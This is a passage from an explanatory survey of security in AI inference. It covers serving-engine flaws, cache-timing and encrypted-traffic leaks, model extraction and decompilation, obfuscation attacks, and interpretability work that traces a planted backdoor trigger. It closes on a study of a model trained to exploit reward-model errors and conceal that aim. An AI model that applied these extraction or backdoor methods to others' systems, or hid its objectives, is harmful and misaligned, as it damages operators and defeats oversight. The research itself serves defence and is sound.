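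The check came some time after the requests that caused the mismatch, so the log showed mostly normal work and successful replies just before the crash. An engineer reading it would probably blame the wrong request. GRIEF's saved trace crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds, so developers can use it to debug the flaw. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* describes a comparable flaw in vLLM, where a particular combination of requests crashes a worker and cuts off every client until someone restarts the worker.

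### What response times reveal

Prefix sharing also leaks information even when it works correctly. If the beginning of a prompt is already in the cache, the first token of the reply arrives sooner. An attacker can send a guess at what someone else wrote, time the first token, and learn whether the server has recently processed the same opening.

The number of timings an attacker needs depends on the size of the difference and the noise. Suppose a cached prompt saves 10 milliseconds, while the network and the scheduler add random variation with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. The attacker averages n timings of the guessed prompt and n timings of a prompt that is certainly not cached. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is 50 × √(2/n) milliseconds. For 10 milliseconds to equal three standard errors, n must be 2 × 15² = 450, or 900 timings in total.

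In practice, the attacker has another problem, because each probe may add the guess to the cache. Every later attempt will then be fast, whether or not anyone else ever sent the guess. The attacker has to wait until the engine discards the entry, and by then it may have discarded the victim's as well. This makes an attack that needs 450 clean timings much harder than it looks from the formula.

A single timing can be enough to tell whether a prompt is cached, if cached and uncached prompts differ greatly in response time. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, tested four models on llama.cpp, an engine that many people run on their own computers. With one model, the average time to the first token was 20 milliseconds for cached prompts and 786 for uncached ones. With another, the averages were 318 and 2,998 milliseconds. When they repeated the test over the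 internet, with an average round trip of 78.4 milliseconds, a simple time cutoff still separated all the cached requests from the uncached ones.

They also simulated noisier connections. The separation stayed perfect with noise of 100 milliseconds. At 500 milliseconds, the probability that a random uncached request took longer than a random cached one fell to between 0.85 and nearly 1, depending on the model, where 0.5 would be pure guessing. (The paper assigns the lowest value to Gemma, the model with by far the largest time difference, so its labels are probably mixed up.)

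These results apply to llama.cpp on a lightly used server. A data-centre GPU processes prompts faster, which shrinks the timing difference, and other customers' requests add noise. The attacker also has to guess the text exactly, starting from its first word, which is hopeless for most private letters but feasible for a standard form in which only a name or a diagnosis varies.

The direct defence is to stop sharing cached text between users who shouldn't see each other's data. An engine can do this by mixing a secret value for each customer into the identifiers of cached blocks, an option vLLM offers. How much this slows the engine depends on how much text the users' prompts have in common. In the example of the 100 employees, the engine can still share the system prompt without losing speed, because it contains nothing private. But if all 100 ask about the same 20,000-token contract, separate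 caches make the engine process two million tokens of contract instead of 20,000. A company could reasonably let everyone with permission to read the contract share one cache.

### What encrypted replies reveal

Someone watching the network can also learn about users' conversations without an account on the server. Encryption hides the content of a message but not its approximate size or when it was sent. Many assistants stream their replies one or a few tokens at a time, so the sizes of the encrypted messages reflect the lengths of the words. A reply about tax law and a reply about a skin rash produce different sequences of sizes and pauses.

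Microsoft researchers used this in an attack called Whisper Leak (2025). They collected many encrypted replies on one sensitive topic and many on other subjects, then trained a classifier to tell them apart from sizes and timing alone. The classifier was accurate for most of the models they tested. An internet provider or anyone on the same wireless network as the user could observe the sizes and timing. The attack reveals whether a conversation is probably about a chosen topic, but does not recover its text.

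Even an accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms, because most conversations are about something else. If one conversation in 10,000 is on the topic and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it raises about ten false alarms for each real case. Its flags may be useless as evidence against a person but still good enough for a government choosing whom to watch more closely.

Several providers responded by adding text of random length to each message. This uses little bandwidth, since the text of one token is usually much smaller than the technical data sent with it. Sending tokens in groups removes more of the pattern but makes the reply appear in jumps. At 50 tokens a second, groups of ten arrive a fifth of a second apart. Sending the whole reply at once hides almost everything except its total length, but the user can't start reading until the reply is finished.

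### Text left behind in memory

A program that releases memory doesn't normally erase it. In 2024, Trail of Bits described a flaw called LeftoverLocals in some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. These chips did not clear a small, fast part of their memory between programs, so an attacker's program could read what another program had left there and reconstruct a chatbot's replies. The attacker needed to run code on the same machine. The fix was to wipe the memory before another program could use it.

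A server's ordinary memory has the same problem. Ibrahim and colleagues put a unique code into each prompt and searched llama.cpp's memory afterwards. After 12 users had taken turns, the researchers could still recover text from 11 of them, in 110 copies totalling about 10.8 megabytes. The copies came from routine steps such as reading the request, inserting it into a chat template, and moving text to a larger block of memory as it grew. Moving part of the model's work to a GPU didn't remove the copies, since the CPU still handled the text.

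They then changed llama.cpp to erase the KV cache and some of the other places that hold prompts. Erasing the cache changed the average response time by less than 0.6% for each of the four models, which is too little to notice. The number of copies fell to 78 and their total size fell by 69%, but text from 11 of the 12 users was still recoverable. To erase prompts completely, programmers first have to find every copy.

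A remote customer can't normally read the data that other customers' requests leave in the server process's memory, but another flaw can expose it, such as the one in Ollama's handling of model files. Restarting the process between customers clears that memory, but reloading a large model each time would be far too slow for most services.

Some servers also save conversations on purpose. llama.cpp has an optional feature that stores the state of a chat so that a user can resume it later. Ibrahim and colleagues gave two clients separate access keys, and the second client was able to load the first client's saved chat in all 200 attempts. The server checked that the key was valid but not that its holder owned the chat. When the second client asked the model to continue, the reply included the first client's secret in 126 of the 200 cases. The rate varied by model, from one in 50 for one to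 50 in 50 for two others, but the server's flaw was the same regardless of the model. Web developers have made this mistake for decades, and they fix it by recording each chat's owner and checking it on every request.

### Isolation that survives a compromised engine

Finding and fixing these faults one by one is slow, especially because the engines change every day. Shi and colleagues' system, GIFT, instead tries to keep users' data separate even if an attacker has taken over the engine. It relies on the fact that the CPU side of an engine moves data without needing to read it.

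A request passes through GIFT in five steps:

1. The user's device turns the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with a key that belongs to that user.
2. vLLM schedules the encrypted request as usual.
3. A separate program called the monitor, which alone controls the GPU, decrypts the data with the key of its stated owner. If vLLM names the wrong owner, the decryption fails.
4. The monitor starts the calculation and keeps a record of who owns each stretch of GPU memory. It refuses any calculation that would combine two users' private data.
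5. The monitor encrypts the result with the owner's key before vLLM sees it.

Tracking ownership for every GPU instruction would be far too slow, since earlier tools that worked this way made GPU programs take about three times as long. GIFT avoids this because language models use only a few, predictable GPU programs. The researchers analyse each program in advance to find which outputs depend on which inputs. The monitor then applies the resulting rules on the CPU while the GPU runs at its normal speed.

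In their tests, GIFT reduced the number of requests a fully loaded server could handle by at most 5% and added negligible delay. A stronger version, which runs the monitor in a TEE, cost up to 7%. The cost rose to 10.7% with speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check. (TEEs have weaknesses of their own, which a later section covers.)

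GIFT would have stopped the sabotage that sent Alice's name to Bob. The monitor has 5,600 lines of code, about 4% as many as vLLM, so auditors have much less to examine. But the delays, the crash and the timing leak would remain, since GIFT's threat model excludes them. GIFT also requires software on the user's device to prepare and encrypt each request, which an ordinary web browser or API client doesn't do today. A customer with very sensitive data may prefer to rent a whole server and give up the savings from sharing.

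### Servers that anyone can reach

All of this assumes that the operator decides who may use the server, but many operators don't. Like Ollama, some components of other engines have no login, because their developers expected them to run on one computer or a private network.

Estimates of how many such servers are reachable from the internet vary widely. Cyera put the number of Ollama servers at about 300,000, while Ibrahim and colleagues counted 32,723 on 4 July 2026. They also counted 1,221 llama.cpp servers, 854 of which disclosed full details of their models. Their count is the better guide to the current scale because it has an exact date, but a single snapshot misses servers that were switched off at the time or that the survey's sources had not found. Some reachable servers may also require a login, so neither figure shows how many are open to abuse. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds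 Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) recommends placing a firewall in front of Ollama, along with a separate program that checks who is making each request.

Connections between the parts of one service need the same protection. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025) reports that the security firm Oligo found nearly identical flaws in several engines, including vLLM, SGLang and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. Each accepted pickle data over an internal connection without checking the sender, so anyone who could reach the connection could run code. In at least a few cases, developers had copied the flawed code from one project to another. Some projects fixed the flaw promptly, but SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve remained unpatched at the time.

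llama.cpp has an optional component, the RPC server, that spreads one model over several machines. It accepts commands from the network without a login. In November 2026, the security company VulnCheck disclosed a flaw in it, CVE-2026-137567, that lets anyone who can reach the component crash it or possibly run code on the machine. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, explains that the server skipped its safety check when a client asked it to copy data into a tensor with zero elements.

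In a simplified version, a program reserves memory addresses 1,000 to 1,999 for the destination but checks those limits only if the destination's declared size is above zero. A client declares a size of zero and an address of 500. The program skips the check, uses the source's size to decide how much to copy, and overwrites whatever is at address 500. The fix is to check the address every time and compare the available space with the number of bytes the program is about to copy.

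The flaw affects builds b11450 to b12657. The developers fixed it in b12658, which they released two days before the disclosure. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 on the current version of the standard scale, while Faisal gives 9.8. Neither reports any attacks. People who run llama.cpp on one machine without the RPC server are not affected. The developers had already called the server "fragile and insecure" and warned against using it on an open network.

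NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* describes a similar, earlier flaw in the same component, in which the server applied none of its limits when a different field was zero. The developers fixed that flaw in build b8492, long before the first build with the November flaw, so somebody added another exception for zero after the first had already caused a problem. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-86317*, the project's issue tracker automatically closed a third report, about a request that makes the server stop, for inactivity. Given this record, updating to b12658 is necessary but more repairs will probably follow, and operators who need the RPC server should allow connections to it only from the machines that share the model.

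## What can be recovered from a model on a device or behind an interface?

A model that runs on the user's own phone avoids the hazards of a shared server. It also works without a network connection and keeps private data on the phone. In exchange, the developer hands a copy of the model to everyone who installs the app, including people who want to take it apart. A model behind an API exposes much less, though its answers still reveal something about its weights. (Theft from the developer's own systems is a separate problem, covered under threat models.)

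### Finding the model inside an app

An Android app is an archive that anyone can unpack with free tools. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng et al., 2026), a review of attacks and defences for AI on mobile devices, describes the simplest extraction method. The analyst unpacks the app and looks for files with known extensions, such as .tflite for Google's mobile format or .mlmodel for Apple's. If the developer has renamed the file, the analyst can search for words typical of AI frameworks, such as the names of layer types. An unencrypted file found this way contains the model's architecture and weights.

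Some developers encrypt the model file, but the app has to decrypt it before it can run the model. An analyst can therefore recover the model without finding the key, by running the app on a phone she controls, watching the function that loads the model, and copying the decrypted model from memory.

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) compiles measurements of how often methods for extracting models from apps work. In the largest study it covers, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. Taking models directly from the app packages worked for 48.81% of all models but only 33.83% of unique ones, which suggests that models used in many apps are the least protected. Many of those are probably public models that anyone could have downloaded, so the total overstates how many trade secrets are exposed.

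Reading decrypted models from memory is less dependable. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Sun and colleagues, which found that 41% of apps with machine learning didn't protect their models at all, and that models could still be extracted from 66% of the apps that did. But when Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, tried the same approach on several apps with encrypted models, it failed on nearly half of the models. Some copies lacked the description of inputs and outputs needed to use the model. In others, the developer had used an unfamiliar decryption function, and the researchers copied memory that didn't hold a valid model. Nayan and colleagues also found that memory and side-channel methods that worked in the laboratory often failed on real apps. An attacker therefore needs more time and skill to extract an encrypted model from a phone, but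 encryption can't keep the model secret from a determined attacker.

A thief may be able to use the model without making a separate copy. A tool called DeMistify, also from 2024, finds the smallest part of an app needed to run its model and generates scripts that call that part directly, bypassing a licence check if necessary. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, it could reuse the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (82.73%).

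### Decompiling a compiled network

Some products have no model file because a deep-learning compiler such as TVM or Glow has translated the network into processor instructions and packed them into one program with the weights. A decompiler such as Ghidra will turn this program into nested loops of multiplications and additions, but the analyst wants to recover the network those loops compute in a form she can run and retrain.

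*Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) presented BTD, one of the first two tools for recovering neural networks from compiled programs. Another group developed the other tool, DnD, in parallel. A network consists of operators, which are steps with exact mathematical definitions. For example, convolution slides a small grid of weights across an image. Compilers produce very different instructions for the same operator, but BTD relies on the underlying mathematics, which stays the same. It recovered networks from 65 programs in 60 hours. For VGG, a network with over 100 million weights, fewer than 0.1% of the recovered weights were wrong when the network was compiled with TVM, and none were wrong when it was compiled with Glow.

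NeuroDeX, the decompiler that Li and colleagues built, goes through the same stages with faster methods:

1. **Identify the operators.** Functions compiled by TVM check the dimensions of their inputs and outputs, so the dimensions appear in the code. One function in the paper expects an input of 1 × 28 × 28 × 28 × 4 and an output of 1 × 112 × 28 × 28. Since 28 × 4 = 112, it only rearranges the same numbers. Where dimensions leave several possibilities, NeuroDeX gives the decompiled code and a short list of candidates to a language model, which picks one.
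2. **Recover the attributes.** These are an operator's settings, such as a convolution's stride S (how far the grid moves at each step) and padding P (how many rows of zeros surround the image). For an input of height I and a grid of height K, the output height is ⌊(I + 2P − K)/S⌋ + 1, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If I = 28, K = 3 and the output height is 14, no padding works with a stride of 1, but a stride of 2 with a padding of 1 gives ⌊27/2⌋ + 1 = 14. NeuroDeX tries small values in order until one pair fits.
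3. **Rebuild the graph.** NeuroDeX runs the program once and records the memory addresses that each function uses. If one function writes its output where another reads its input, the two operators are connected. Any valid input will do, even a meaningless picture, because every operator runs every time.
4. **Read out the weights.** NeuroDeX copies them from memory and puts them back into standard order, since compilers rearrange weights for speed.

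The compiler complicates the first stage by merging operators, such as a convolution and the addition that follows it. In these cases, NeuroDeX identifies the instruction that first reads each extra input and traces the value until it reaches an addition or a multiplication.

Li and colleagues tested NeuroDeX on 96 programs compiled from 12 networks. Among the 88 programs without quantization, it correctly identified 99.22% of the operators in those compiled with TVM and 97.62% in those compiled with Glow. After the researchers fixed the remaining errors, the recovered networks gave nearly identical results to the originals. Some fixes were automatic, but half of the operator errors required someone to read the decompiled code.

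Quantization stores weights with less precision, usually as small whole numbers with a scale factor, to save memory. It makes recovery harder because the compiler can combine the scale factor with other multiplications, so the analyst gets each layer's weights only up to an unknown multiple. Across the eight quantized programs, the recovered network's top label matched the original's for 72% of test images on average, with a worst result of 26.4%.

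In half of these programs, the scale differed from operator to operator, so the researchers kept the recovered weights fixed and trained only the missing scales, using 5,000 images labelled by the original program. This gave at least 73% agreement in each case. Training all the weights from scratch with the same architecture and images gave no more than 0.6%, so the recovered weights, even without their scales, were far more useful than the labelled images alone.

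Li and colleagues also criticise the evidence for BTD, which identifies operators with a classifier trained on labelled examples. They found that about 57.9% of its training data for TVM also appeared in its test set (18.3% for Glow). A classifier can score well on such a test by memorising examples. After they removed the overlap and retrained the classifier, BTD identified between 55% and 80% of TVM operators on average, depending on the compiler's version and settings.

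The criticism is convincing but affects only the first stage. When the researchers corrected BTD's operator errors by hand, BTD recovered all the networks accurately, though more slowly than NeuroDeX. NeuroDeX's own scores could have a similar weakness because it used GPT-4o. OpenAI hasn't published that model's training data, so nobody outside the company can rule out that it included similar compiled code.

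None of this has been tried on a large language model. All 12 networks process images, and the largest has 138 million weights, about a fiftieth as many as a small language model with seven billion. Li and colleagues explain that no mature method exists for compiling a language model into a standalone program, and that its attention calculations would break up into many low-level operators that are hard to reassemble. Language models on laptops and phones are no safer from copying, though, because inference engines usually load their weights from a separate file, which an analyst can take without decompiling anything.

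### What an interface gives away

A customer of a hosted model sees only its answers and, through some interfaces, scores for the tokens the model considered. Developers use these scores to measure how confident the model was, but the scores also reveal something about its internal design.

Just before choosing a token, a language model reduces the whole prompt to a list of numbers, whose length is the model's hidden dimension. The final layer multiplies this list by a matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden dimension of two, and its final layer turns the hidden numbers (a, b) into the scores (a, b, a + b, a − b).

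One prompt might lead to the hidden numbers (2, 1) and the scores (2, 1, 3, 1). Another leads to (1, 3) and the scores (1, 3, 4, −2). A third leads to (3, 4) and the scores (3, 4, 7, −1), which are the sum of the first two sets of scores. Every further set will also be a weighted sum of the first two, because only two hidden numbers determine all four scores. An attacker who has never seen the final layer can collect sets of scores, find that they are all weighted sums of the same two, and conclude that the hidden dimension is two.

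The same reasoning works for a real model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096. The attacker sends somewhat more than 4,096 different prompts and counts the independent directions in the answers. Rounding adds a little noise in every direction, so she looks for the point where the directions suddenly become much weaker. Interfaces normally return log probabilities instead of raw scores, which shifts all the scores in one answer by the same amount. Subtracting one token's value from all the others removes the shift.

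The building blocks also reveal most of the final layer. In the toy model, an attacker can't tell whether the hidden numbers were (a, b) or, for example, (a + b, a − b) with a different matrix, because both give the same scores, so she learns the matrix only up to a change of this kind. The attack reveals nothing about the earlier layers, which do most of the model's computation.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues carried out this attack on commercial models. OpenAI's interface returned scores for only a few of the most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise the score of any token they chose. By raising the scores of different tokens in turn, the researchers brought each one into the visible list and worked out its original score. For less than $20, they recovered the final layers of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and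 found that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found, but didn't publish, the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000.

OpenAI and Google responded by changing their interfaces to make the attack harder. The researchers had suggested preventing customers from combining the two options, adding noise to the scores, and limiting how often customers could adjust the scores. A provider can also stop returning scores, but then honest developers lose a useful measure.

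Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) later used the same geometry to compress a model's scores without losing information and then reconstruct hidden prompts from them (*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*). In one test, their method raised the share of exactly recovered prompts from 17% to 60%. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) showed that a model's scores also lie on a particular high-dimensional ellipse, which can identify the model that produced them (*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*). They extracted the ellipse from small models but considered this infeasible for commercial-size models. Neither method recovers a model's inner layers.

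### Copying behaviour

Distillation copies a model's behaviour without recovering its inner layers. Someone sends the model many prompts, collects its replies, and trains another model to give similar ones. The copy may have a different architecture and completely different weights. It is usually good at the tasks the prompts covered but may be poor at others. Developers often distil their own large models into small, cheap ones, so the technique is objectionable only when someone uses it on another company's model against that company's terms.

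Distillation needs only text, so hiding the scores doesn't prevent it, and the prompts can look like ordinary use. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, so a per-account limit would have to be strict to have much effect. The same month, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that someone had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to copy its reasoning.

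These figures are the companies' own, and outsiders can't check them without the account records. Even if they are right, they don't show how much the copying improved the copiers' models. Someone who steals the weights immediately has the original model with all its abilities, but distilling it means paying to train a copy and only then finding out what that copy can do.

### How well protection works

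Protecting a model on a device is difficult because the model must still compute the right answers on hardware the attacker owns. The table lists the main approaches, with their drawbacks as reported in the review by Huang and colleagues.

| Protection | Measured cost | How an attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming and restructuring the model (ModelObfuscator) | About 1% more time and 20% more memory | Observing the app while it runs |
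| Changing the weights so that they are correct only in combination (DynaMO) | 28.1% more memory | Observation still recovers 52.52% of the weights, down from 98.76% |
| Making the model depend on a key from its own app (MMGuard) | 449 milliseconds more at startup, on average | Altering or imitating the check, which runs inside the app |
| Running a whole language model in a TEE (TZ-LLM) | First token 5.2–28.3% later, the rest 1.3–4.9% slower | Attacking the TEE itself |
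| Disguising the weights and sending them to an ordinary GPU (ArrowCloak) | 46% more time than the same split without the disguise | Comparing the disguised weights with a public model |
| Adding a watermark (THEMIS) | Up to 12.76% lower accuracy when the app's label file is missing | Converting the stolen model or filtering its output |

Running everything inside a TEE gives the strongest protection of these, and the delays measured for TZ-LLM seem acceptable. But TZ-LLM needs special software to share the phone's AI chip with the TEE, and according to the review, mobile systems have no widely adopted way for app developers to set this up. Many researchers have therefore tried keeping only light calculations in the TEE and sending the heavy matrix multiplications, with disguised weights, to a GPU that the attacker can observe.

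To see how the disguise works, suppose the input is (1, 2) and the weight matrix has the columns (1, 2) and (3, 4). Each output is the dot product of the input and a column, so the correct outputs are 1×1 + 2×2 = 5 and 1×3 + 2×4 = 11. The TEE multiplies the first column by 10 and the second by 2, swaps them, and sends (6, 8) and (10, 20) to the GPU. The GPU returns 22 and 50. The TEE swaps these back to 50 and 22, divides them by 10 and 2, and gets 5 and 11.

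The GPU never sees the true weights, but the scaled column (10, 20) still points in the same direction as the original (1, 2), because the second number is twice the first in both. Companies usually build such models by training a public model further, which changes its weights only slightly. If the public model has a column (1, 2.1), an attacker can match it to (10, 20) and undo the swap and most of the scaling.

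Zhou, Li and colleagues (September 2026) generalised this weakness in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*. They showed that the disguises in seven published schemes are all combinations of four operations: reordering columns, rescaling them, changing a small fraction of the entries, and adding noise confined to a few directions. None of these hides the columns' directions well. The changed entries are too few to tilt a column much, and the noise doesn't affect directions outside those few.

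Their attack, Collapse, records the disguised weights several times as the TEE changes its keys. It lines up the columns across the recordings, removes the noise, matches the columns to those of the public model, and then briefly trains the result on at most 1% of the original amount of task data. The researchers tested it on five of the schemes with four models of up to 1.5 billion weights. The copies averaged 90.3% to 90.6% accuracy, depending on the scheme, compared with 91.1% for the true weights and 62.5% for an attacker with only the public model and the same data.

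These tests covered sorting texts and images into categories, so they don't show how well a stolen model would write. Each attack was run once. The attack also needs the public model that the developer started from. A model trained from scratch would be harder to attack this way, but few app developers train their own.

Zhou and colleagues then proposed a stronger disguise that mixes several columns together, and several rows as well. It reduced the copies' average accuracy to 62.2%, about what the attacker could get without seeing the weights. They tested it only against the original Collapse attack, without adapting it to the new disguise, and don't claim that the disguise is secure in general. The history of these schemes is a good reason for caution, because ArrowCloak, published in 2025, was designed to stop an attack that had defeated earlier disguises, and Collapse defeated it a year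 later.

The disguise is also slow for now. In the researchers' prototype, one block of a small language model took 903 milliseconds, of which the GPU's calculations took about 5. Disguising, transferring and restoring data took the rest. At these speeds the GPU hardly helps, although the prototype is written in Python and a product would be faster.

A watermark helps an owner prove theft afterwards but does not prevent it. The owner plants a backdoor in the model so that inputs with a secret mark get an unusual answer. If a rival's app gives the same answer to those inputs, the owner has evidence of copying without seeing the rival's weights. Huang and colleagues, who built THEMIS, added watermarks to the models in 327 of 403 apps from Google Play (81.14%). In their review, Huang, Zheng and colleagues warn that a thief may disrupt the answers the owner relies on by converting the model to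 another format or letting the app process its output. If an app doesn't give the expected answer, that is therefore only weak evidence that nobody copied the model.

### What defenders gain from the same skills

A developer can learn what her app exposes by attacking the finished version before release. She unpacks it and searches for readable models, then runs it on a phone she controls and checks whether a complete model appears in memory. If her extraction tool fails, she should find out why before concluding that the encryption worked. In the *THEMIS* pilot, some failures came from missing descriptions of inputs and outputs, and the researchers filled such gaps by recording the data the app exchanged with its model.

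She should also check whether the app will accept a modified model. In 2021, researchers used a technique called DeepPayload to insert a backdoor into models already shipped in apps. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that it worked on 54 of 116 Android apps. An attacker would still have to persuade people to install the altered app, for instance through an unofficial app store. Verifying the model's fingerprint when the app starts would catch a simple replacement, but an attacker who can change the app can also remove the check.

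Recovered models also allow more realistic tests of how easily someone can fool an app. Adversarial examples are much easier to find when the tester can calculate how each small change to the input affects the output. Models shipped to phones normally lack the functions for this calculation. REOM, a 2024 tool, restores them by converting the model back to an ordinary format. It worked for 92.6% of 244 models from real apps. Attacks on the converted models succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for attacks that used only the inputs and outputs. A developer who tests her app only from the outside could therefore think it far more robust than it is.

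App stores could use these methods on a larger scale. Huang, Zhang and colleagues designed THEMIS so that a store could extract the model from each submitted app, watermark it and rebuild the app, since many developers lack the expertise to do this themselves. The store could then query suspicious apps automatically. Developers would have to let the store alter their apps, and THEMIS failed on some apps because they were protected against rebuilding or used unfamiliar decryption methods.

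Research on defences has concentrated on model theft, perhaps more than the risks justify. In the 61 papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, about a quarter of the attack papers but half of the defence papers dealt with theft. About a third of the attack papers dealt with adversarial examples, but the review found no papers on defending against them. For an app that checks identity documents or recognises skin cancer, a wrong answer could easily do more harm than a copied model. Its developer might reasonably focus on making the model harder to fool, accept that determined attackers will extract it, and keep anything more valuable on a server.

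## Can reverse engineering show what a trained network has learned?

A decompiler such as NeuroDeX can recover a network's layers and weights, but knowing the weights isn't enough to explain why the network gives one answer rather than another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the aim as a complete specification of that computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode (an informal outline of a program). Such a specification would help security teams, who can test only a tiny fraction of possible inputs and may miss a backdoor triggered by a single phrase. An analyst who understood the computation could find the backdoor without guessing the phrase.

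### Is a network like a compiled program?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah (2022), one of the field's founders, compares a neural network to compiled software. He treats the weights as the compiled program, or binary, and the architecture as the processor that runs it. Activations, the numbers a network computes for a particular input, correspond to the program's memory, and features correspond to its variables. A feature is roughly a meaningful property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French", although Olah admits that the term is hard to define.

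The comparison helps explain how anyone could understand a system with too many possible inputs to try. An analyst doesn't need to open every possible picture in the photo viewer, because the code is a finite description of what happens to all of them. A network's weights are also a finite description of what happens to its inputs. There may be hundreds of billions of weights, but Olah points out that operating systems are also very large, and people often understand them eventually. He expects networks to be at least as difficult.

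However, the two have very different origins. A programmer divided the photo viewer into functions, and compiling keeps much of that structure, so an analyst can often guess what a sensible programmer meant. Training adjusts a network's weights in whatever way improves its results, so there is no original source code to recover, and there may be no short description of how the network works.

A network's memory is also harder to read than a program's. Most bytes in a program's memory represent one thing. Olah says a neuron sometimes corresponds to one feature in the same way. But many neurons respond to several unrelated features.

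Suppose a network represents three topics with only two neurons. Cooking produces the activations (1, 0), law produces (0, 1) and football produces (1, 1). An analyst who labels the first neuron "cooking" will be wrong whenever the text is about football. The activations (1, 1) could also come from a text about both cooking and law, but if such texts are rare, the network seldom makes a mistake. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. According to *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability*, networks can use it without losing performance as long as features are rarely active.

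### A network small enough to work by hand

Exclusive-or is a rule that gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network with two hidden neurons can compute it:

h1 = max(0, x + y)

h2 = max(0, x + y − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

| x | y | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

On these inputs, h1 counts the ones, and h2 is active only when both inputs are 1. Subtracting twice h2 then cancels the count of two.

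Tripling the input weights of h1 gives h1 = max(0, 3x + 3y), and dividing its output weight by three makes the output h1/3 − 2·h2. Three weights have changed, but the output is the same for every input, because max(0, 3z) is three times max(0, z). Any other positive factor would work, and so would swapping the two neurons. The function therefore doesn't determine the weights. This is a fairly mild problem, since a compiler can also store the same variable in different places.

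A more serious problem is that another network can get the same answers in a different way. Let h1 = max(0, x − y), h2 = max(0, y − x) and output = h1 + h2. This network also computes exclusive-or on zeros and ones, but by comparing the inputs instead of counting them. No test limited to zeros and ones can distinguish the two networks, though they differ on other inputs. For x = 2 and y = 0, the first gives 0 and the second gives 2.

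Someone who can change a network's internal values can distinguish the counting network from the comparing network by forcing h2 to zero. This changes only the answer for (1, 1) in the counting network, from 0 to 2, and only the answer for (0, 1) in the comparing network, from 1 to 0. An analyst who claims that a network counts can predict the change for (1, 1) before running the test, and a wrong prediction would refute the claim.

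Trained networks can be much more ambiguous than this. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a small network that learned exclusive-or from examples. The researchers searched it for circuits, meaning parts of the network that carry out a behaviour, and found 85 that gave every correct answer when run alone. Each could be read as a diagram of logic gates in about 536 ways on average. Further interventions might rule out many of these explanations, but a large language model has vastly more candidates.

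### How researchers find features and circuits

To separate features that share neurons, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of features from a much longer list. As Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, set out, it approximates a list of activations x as

x ≈ b + a1·d1 + a2·d2 + …

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction representing one feature, and each a is that feature's strength, which is never negative. Training favours a close approximation that uses few features. In the example with three topics, the activations (1, 1) fit either football alone or cooking and law together, and the preference for few features selects football. A person or another model then labels each feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

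Researchers commonly use activation patching to trace a circuit. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy the activations at one point from the first run into the second, and see whether the second output changes to match the first. If it does, that point carries the relevant information.

Researchers have used reverse engineering to trace a backdoor from trigger to output in Gaperon, a family of English and French models. The developers had planted a harmless backdoor that makes the models continue an English text in French after a particular Latin phrase. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) identifies three stages in the version with eight billion weights. The first 10% to 20% of the layers combine the phrase's nine tokens into a signal, the middle layers pass it on, and the last layers turn it into French. A simple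 classifier trained to recognise languages still labels the text as English in the middle layers, so a defence that checked those layers for signs of French would miss the backdoor.

Antoun and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to find features that respond to the Latin phrase, and to another phrase that switches the text to German. At one layer, the best features for French and German both detected their phrases with an F1 score of 0.946, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. To test whether such features caused the switch, the researchers added them to ordinary English prompts. The text switched to French in up to 95% of cases, but to German in only 7%. Removing the selected features from prompts that contained the trigger cut the switching rate by 38 percentage points for French and 2 for German.

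Features that respond to a trigger can therefore be good for detecting it without being useful for repairing the model. Some of the difference between the languages is probably due to the training data, less than 1% of which was German. Inserting an imprecise autoencoder can itself disrupt the backdoor, so the researchers counted a removal only if the model still switched languages at least half the time with the autoencoder in place.

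### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Auditors usually don't know what they are looking for. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested four teams under that condition. The researchers trained a model to exploit errors in a reward model, an automatic judge that scores replies during training, and to conceal this objective. Three teams had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send prompts, as a customer would.

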